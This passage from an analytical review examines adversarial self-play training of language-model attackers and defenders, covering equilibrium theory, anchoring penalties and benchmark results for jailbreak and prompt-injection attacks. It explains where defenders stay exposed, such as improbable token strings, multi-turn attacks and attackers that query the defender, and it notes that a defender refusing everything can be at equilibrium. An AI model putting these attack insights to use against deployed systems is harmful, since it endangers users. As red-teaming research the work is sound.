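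The anchor can make the defender much weaker. Suppose the attacker's reference model plays type 1 once in 100 rounds, while the defender's reference model guards each type half the time. The table compares the defender's worst-case loss in this case with the loss when both reference models pick each type half the time.

| β | Attacker's reference plays type 1 half the time | Attacker's reference plays type 1 once in 100 |
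|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

At β = 1, the penalised attacker plays type 1 in only 13% of rounds, so the defender mostly guards against type 2. The defender gains 0.22 per round in training, but an attacker without the penalty could win 2.11 per round by always playing type 1. If the reference models already played the Nash equilibrium, however, the anchored QRE would equal it at every β.

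For language models, the neglected attacks are likely to be strings that a model would almost never write. Suppose an attack contains 20 strange tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference model, and scores 2 points more than an ordinary attack. Self-RedTeam uses β = 0.01, so the higher score multiplies the attack's probability by e²⁰⁰, but its reference probability is only about e⁻²³⁰. The fully trained attacker would use it about once in 10¹³ attempts. AdvGame uses β = 0.1, which makes such an attack even rarer.

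Paulus and colleagues deliberately accept this restriction because searching all possible strings is infeasible. They keep the attacker close to readable text and leave unreadable attacks to filters that flag improbable input. This is reasonable if the filters work, but the defender's own worst-case loss over all strings may be much higher than its loss in training.

A developer may also test the defender with different smoothing than it had in training. Liu and colleagues sample replies at temperature 1 during training and at temperature 0 in their safety tests. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the tests miss bad replies that it would give only occasionally at temperature 1. The defender usually loses little by being predictable, because it sees the prompt before replying. But a company that deployed the model at temperature 1 would bring those bad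 replies back.

### How many actions a language model has

A limit on length keeps the number of possible answers finite, as the theorem requires, but the number is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁵⁰⁰, answers of 500 tokens. The natural logarithm of this number is

500 × ln(100,000) ≈ 5,756

If the attacker has no more options than that and the players smooth with an entropy bonus, the earlier bound guarantees a Nash gap of at most 0.1 when

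τ ≤ 0.1 / (2 × 5,756) ≈ 0.0000087

or about 9 in a million. (This treats the answer to each prompt as a separate choice. Softmax over complete plans for every possible prompt would need a far lower temperature.) Self-RedTeam's penalty weight of 0.01 is more than 1,000 times as high. At a temperature of 0.01, the bound on the gap is 115 points, which is useless for a game scored between −1 and 1.

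The bound is so loose because it allows for players that spread their probability over every possible string, almost all of them nonsense. Anchoring gives a much better bound for the defender. Let S be the set of best replies to a prompt, and let π₀(S) be their combined probability under the reference model. The defender could imitate the reference model but give only replies in S, at a penalty of β ln(1/π₀(S)). At the anchored optimum, its score on that prompt is therefore at most this far below the best possible. If refusing is best and the reference model refuses once in 100 attempts, the shortfall at β = 0.01 is at most 0.046 points, however many ways there are to word a refusal.

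The same formula gives a much weaker guarantee for the attacker. If the attacker's best option is the attack with 20 strange tokens, the formula allows a shortfall of up to 2.3 points, more than the whole range of scores. An anchored equilibrium can therefore protect the defender well against attacks the reference model might plausibly write, while leaving it exposed to others.

The number of actions has less effect on the number of rounds. Dziwoki and Horčík's bound grows only with ln(n), so with 10²⁵⁰⁰ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, it gives about 1.2 million rounds for a gap of 0.1. But in every round each player would have to find the best of 10²⁵⁰⁰ strings, which no training method can do reliably.

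### What an equilibrium would guarantee

By Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1, a defender at a Nash equilibrium is safe according to the judge's scores, but it need not be useful. La Malfa and colleagues point out that a defender that refuses everything can be at equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no reply scores above zero. A refusal scores zero by assumption, so the defender can't improve on refusing. The attacker can't gain either, because every prompt gets a refusal, so the two are at equilibrium. An ideal defender that refuses malicious prompts and answers all others well is also at equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders would get the same training score against it, zero.

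To prevent blanket refusal, Liu and colleagues make the attacker rewrite benign requests as well as harmful ones, a step they describe as critical. This works because of Self-RedTeam's rewards. With each part worth 1 point, a defender that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on benign ones. The attacker would therefore switch to benign prompts, and the defender would then do better by answering them. Refusing everything is thus not an equilibrium under these rewards, although it is one in the theorem's simplified game.

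An equilibrium under these rewards would guarantee more than the theorem does. A defender can score 2 on every prompt by refusing the harmful ones and answering the benign ones harmlessly. If an equilibrium defender scored less on any prompt, the attacker would send that prompt. So if the attacker can send any prompt, the defender must be safe and helpful on all of them, at least by the judge's labels. This argument ignores the format and faithfulness bonuses and the penalty for drifting from the original model.

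The training data also discourage blanket refusal. A quarter of the prompts are benign seeds that go to the defender unchanged, so refusing everything lowers the defender's average reward by at least 0.5 points per exchange, whatever the attacker does. But the defender could still learn to answer these plain requests and refuse anything that looks suspicious. To prevent that, the attacker has to keep writing benign prompts that look harmful, which the faithfulness bonus rewards.

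Liu and colleagues say that their theorem applies unchanged when rules on format and faithfulness limit each side's strategies, but this needs an extra assumption. Their proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses every prompt, and the rules forbid refusing benign prompts. The proof still works if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, such as one that refuses only harmful requests. The proof also requires that the attacker be free to repeat any prompt that beats the defender. If the rules exclude a prompt, the theorem doesn't show that the defender would answer it safely.

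## What do the experiments show about convergence and robustness?

Self-play has made language models considerably harder to attack, but none of the experiments on Self-RedTeam, AdvGame or GPT-Red shows whether the attacker and defender converge.

### Testing a frozen defender

To estimate a defender's worst-case loss, a developer can freeze it and train a new attacker against it. The new attacker should have more computing power than the original training partner and as much information as possible, including the defender's replies, token probabilities and even weights. As long as the defender makes fresh random choices each time, the extra information only helps the attacker find its best response sooner. But allowing new kinds of attack, such as conversations over several turns, makes it a different game, so the results would matter for deployment but wouldn't show whether the original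 training had converged.

A test of convergence also needs a new defender, trained against the frozen attacker. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed when the original pair play each other. If a new attacker raises this to 30% and a new defender lowers it to 3%, the attacker could gain 25 points and the defender 2, so the estimated Nash gap is 27 points. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show whether the gap is shrinking. Hammar and Stadler tracked their intrusion game this way. Testing with only one new attacker can understate the worst-case loss, so the developer should train several and use the highest figure.

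A flat attack success rate during training is much weaker evidence. In the guarding game, an attacker that plays type 1 a third of the time earns 1/3 per round against any defender. Its average payoff would stay flat even if the defender drifted to always guarding 2, which has a worst-case loss of 3. The success rate can also flatten because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks, or because both sides are improving at the same pace. In the noisy guarding game, a weak defender looked good because the attacker misread the guards.

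A changing success rate can be just as hard to interpret. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained against each other for three cycles. The attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but the average convincingness of its successful attacks fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5, and a success measure that takes quality into account fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

Liu and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues, and Wallace and colleagues all attack their finished defenders, but none of them reports training a new attacker against one. La Malfa and colleagues come closer by testing attackers against defenders from a rival method, but those attackers had trained with other partners. *Learning to Attack and Defend* does train an attacker against a frozen defender, both for red teaming and to prepare the attacker for joint training. The same procedure would provide the missing test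 if the defender had already finished joint training. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which uses self-play for multi-turn attacks, tests each trained role against the untrained model. This shows whether each role has improved, but an untrained attacker is unlikely to find a trained defender's worst weaknesses.

### How robust are the defenders?

The best available substitute is to run existing attacks that adapt to the frozen defender. Liu and colleagues used three of these. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a prompt based on the target's replies, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by selection and mutation, and X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns. The other 11 of their 14 benchmarks use fixed prompts. They trained five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that Llama model without its safety training. They report results against adaptive attacks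 for the Qwen models.

| Attack success, before → after Self-RedTeam | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Every figure improved, but X-Teaming used only 50 harmful requests, so a fall from 88% to 80% is four fewer successes and could be chance. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 95%" is for plain harmful requests, which already rarely worked. Llama's failure rate on one set of these requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

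The remaining failures suggest that training stopped short of a Nash equilibrium. According to Liu and colleagues' theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium would respond safely to every prompt the game allows. PAIR and AutoDAN each end with a single prompt, which the game allows, yet both beat every model on more than 10% of requests. Different judges scored the training and these attacks, which may explain some of the failures. The penalty for drifting from the original model also means that the training target was an anchored equilibrium, which can be less safe than a Nash equilibrium. X-Teaming's successes don't show whether training reached equilibrium, because its attacks are multi-turn and Self-RedTeam's game lasts a single turn.

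Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100% during training, which they take as a sign of progress toward the safe equilibrium. But the five finished models gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, the dataset that had supplied their plain training requests.

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 7B. They attacked the models with PAIR, a branching version of PAIR called TAP, and GCG, which uses the defender's weights to search for often unreadable strings. They also used AdvGame's own attacker, which got ten attempts at each request.

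| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, fixed HarmBench prompts | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Attack success, TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Attack success, GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Attack success, AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
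| Score on Arena-Hard, a test of helpfulness | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

AdvGame's defender was much more robust than Self-RedTeam's to readable attacks and more helpful on Arena-Hard, though it refused slightly more benign requests. Its robustness advantage disappeared against GCG, as one would expect when a penalty keeps the training attacker close to readable text. The training attacker succeeded on 11.3% of requests and GCG on 25.3%, so the training attacker's success rate understated the worst case by more than half.

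The results for Llama are less clear. AdvGame again did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP and about as well against GCG, but it answered only 69.9% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 98.8% for the original model. Attacks from DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts collected from the wild, succeeded 42.0% of the time against AdvGame and 32.3% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had to train the Self-RedTeam version of Llama themselves. It answered 72.8% of the benign prompts, while Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own version. The Qwen comparison is more reliable because it used a model that Liu and colleagues had trained.

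GPT-Red's effect is easier to see on a deployed model than on its training partners. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, then ran GPT-Red against it in a repeat of a 2025 prompt-injection challenge. Wallace and colleagues report that the average attack success rate was below 4% and had fallen with each model tested since GPT-5.3. The human-written attacks from the original challenge all failed. On harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. One used the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after training had used only the weaker half. Others used datasets, or a whole field of work (agentic coding), that the researchers had kept out of training. Label errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests and may explain part of the shortfall.

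An average attack success rate of 4% is compatible with very different worst cases. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, the defender would be highly vulnerable in those and almost secure in the rest. The 4% was also measured against GPT-Red, whose attacks had supplied the training data. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red had not found.

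### Does the attacker need to learn?

These gains might come from training on disguised attacks, whether or not the attacker adapts to the defender. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender alone. Both versions in the table also trained on examples of helpful answers, which preserve the model's conversational ability.

| Attack success, self-play / defender alone | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
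|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% / 65.5% | 17.8% / 19.3% | 33.0% / 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9% / 56.6% | 16.1% / 15.9% | 22.2% / 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.2% / 50.5% | 6.4% / 8.4% | 10.6% / 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% / 25.9% | 14.4% / 13.7% | 23.9% / 23.0% |
| Llama without safety training | 24.0% / 43.2% | 22.1% / 26.0% | 39.6% / 45.2% |

Self-play was clearly better on WildJailbreak, but slightly worse on DAN for four of the five models. Without the examples of helpful answers, its advantage was more consistent. It did better on HarmBench for all five models and on DAN for four, though the Qwen models lost much of their conversational quality.

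The defenders trained alone apparently saw only plain requests, so this comparison mixes the benefit of disguised prompts with the benefit of an attacker that adapts. A better control is an attacker that rewrites prompts but doesn't improve. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) uses such an attacker as a baseline for agents that work with tools. Paulus and colleagues tried this control with AdvGame on Qwen2.5 7B, training the attacker only to produce output in the right format. They also tested two other changes to the method.

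| Attack success | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6% | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| No moving average of the models | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% |

Most of AdvGame's improvement didn't require a learning attacker. Training with a fixed attacker produced 87% of the full reduction in failures on WildJailbreak, 99% on HarmBench and 82% on DAN. Training the attacker too roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, and it might matter more against adaptive attacks, which these fixed prompts don't test.

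Removing the moving average hurt results the most. Each side then generated its training data with its latest model, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to recent changes. This fits the theory, in which players who respond only to the latest opponent can spiral away from equilibrium, but the experiment doesn't show that spiralling was the cause.

Wallace and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a learning attacker. They trained a smaller GPT-5-series defender against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose fastest with the self-play attacker and ended highest.

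### Do the two sides settle down?

In a long self-play run on the same kind of task, Wallace and colleagues saw the attack success rate dip repeatedly. The attacker found a strategy that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. They describe this as healthy learning, and it also means the current strategies were still changing. Ordinary fictitious play shows similar shifts while its averages converge, so the dips don't rule out convergence of the average iterate.

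They also played saved attackers against saved defenders. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, against old and new defenders alike. This is good evidence that the attacker was making real progress, because if the two sides had been cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, later attackers should have lost ground against some of the older defenders. It also shows that the attacker had not converged early in the run, since it kept improving after that.

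A defender may still forget how to handle old attacks. *DACE* (2026), which builds on the game used in MAGIC, describes joint training as drifting toward a state in which the attacker relies on a few profitable attacks and the defender forgets earlier ones. It measures forgetting between times t₀ and t as

F = average of [success rate at time t − success rate at time t₀]

where both rates are for the attacks in use at t₀. A positive F means that the later defender is more vulnerable to the old attacks. DACE's remedy is to keep replaying earlier attacks to the defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* does something similar and gives priority to cases the model handled badly. Both methods bring training closer to fictitious play, in which old moves never drop out of the tally.

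Attackers also tend to become repetitive, especially when the defender doesn't change. Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from late in each kind of training and had GPT-4o sort them into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86% of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. Measured as 2^H, where H is the entropy in bits, the attacks were as varied as 1.9 equally common tactics with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies and did worse against unfamiliar defenders, but their self-play runs with a single learning defender often collapsed too.

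An attacker that always uses the same attack can still be a best response to a fixed defender, provided no other attack does more damage. However, training may settle on a good attack and never find the best one, which is another reason to train several attackers. A narrow attacker is more harmful in self-play because the defender gets no practice against other attacks.

It isn't clear why attackers' attacks become less varied during training. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sets out several possible causes for a Qwen2.5 14B attacker trained against a small Phi-4 defender. If the attacks narrowed because the defender kept adapting, they should narrow less, or not at all, against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues found the opposite. The reward may be the cause. If the attacks that succeed are less varied than the attacks the model generates, rewarding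 success will make the attacker repetitive. The updates may also be too large, in which case halving the learning rate should prevent the narrowing. A companion study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), describes a setup in which the attacker gets two updates for each defender update and earns 1 point for a successful attack and nothing otherwise. This reward gives the attacker no incentive to vary its attacks beyond what the defender's changes require. If the reward is the cause, self-play may only delay the narrowing, and a short training run could end with diverse attacks because it stopped before they narrowed.

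### Does it matter what the players see?

Self-RedTeam comes closest to testing concealment with a version in which neither the attacker nor the defender reasons before acting. The effect of removing reasoning depended on the model. Without reasoning, Llama answered only 53% of benign prompts that looked harmful, compared with 85% when it reasoned privately. For the copy of Llama without safety training, the figures were 47% and 92%. The three Qwen models' scores changed by less than six points, and the 7B model did slightly better without reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found that attackers that didn't reason produced the least varied attacks.

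This shows that reasoning can help, but it doesn't show whether hiding the reasoning matters, because no version let the opponent read it. Such a version would be hard to interpret anyway. The reasoning often states the harmful request the attacker is trying to disguise, so a defender that read it would in effect see the seed.

The evidence is better on what an attacker gains from access to the defender. Wallace and colleagues tested several attackers against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the prompt-injection challenge. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers without access to the defender, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the defender first. GPT-Red, which had trained with such access, did best.

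That comparison gives the attacker extra attempts as well as extra information. In another experiment, the researchers gave a frozen attacker the same number of queries under two conditions. It either made all its attempts independently or saw the result of each before writing the next. Seeing the results raised its success rate, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

Even this doesn't isolate the value of seeing the defender's moves, because the results can include a judge's feedback as well as the defender's behaviour and token probabilities. The feedback alone is useful. If exactly one of ten drafts would work, five independent random picks include it 41% of the time, while an attacker that avoids drafts it knows have failed finds it within five tries 50% of the time. Wallace and colleagues do not report an attacker that sees only its scores, which would be needed to separate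 the effect of feedback from that of observing the defender.

Training can partly make up for not seeing the defender's replies. AdvGame's attacker never reads a reply, but with ten attempts it beat the original Qwen model on 55.6% of requests, compared with 45.0% for PAIR, which does read them. Against the original Llama model, PAIR did better, succeeding on 42.5% of requests compared with AdvGame's 34.4%. The two methods use different attacking models and numbers of queries, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reading replies.

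In all these comparisons, the attacker faces a defender that has stopped learning. They show that access to the defender helps an attacker find a better response, which is useful when testing a frozen model. They can't show whether self-play converges with that access and fails to converge without it. GPT-Red could query its defenders throughout training, and Wallace and colleagues report no matching self-play run without that access.
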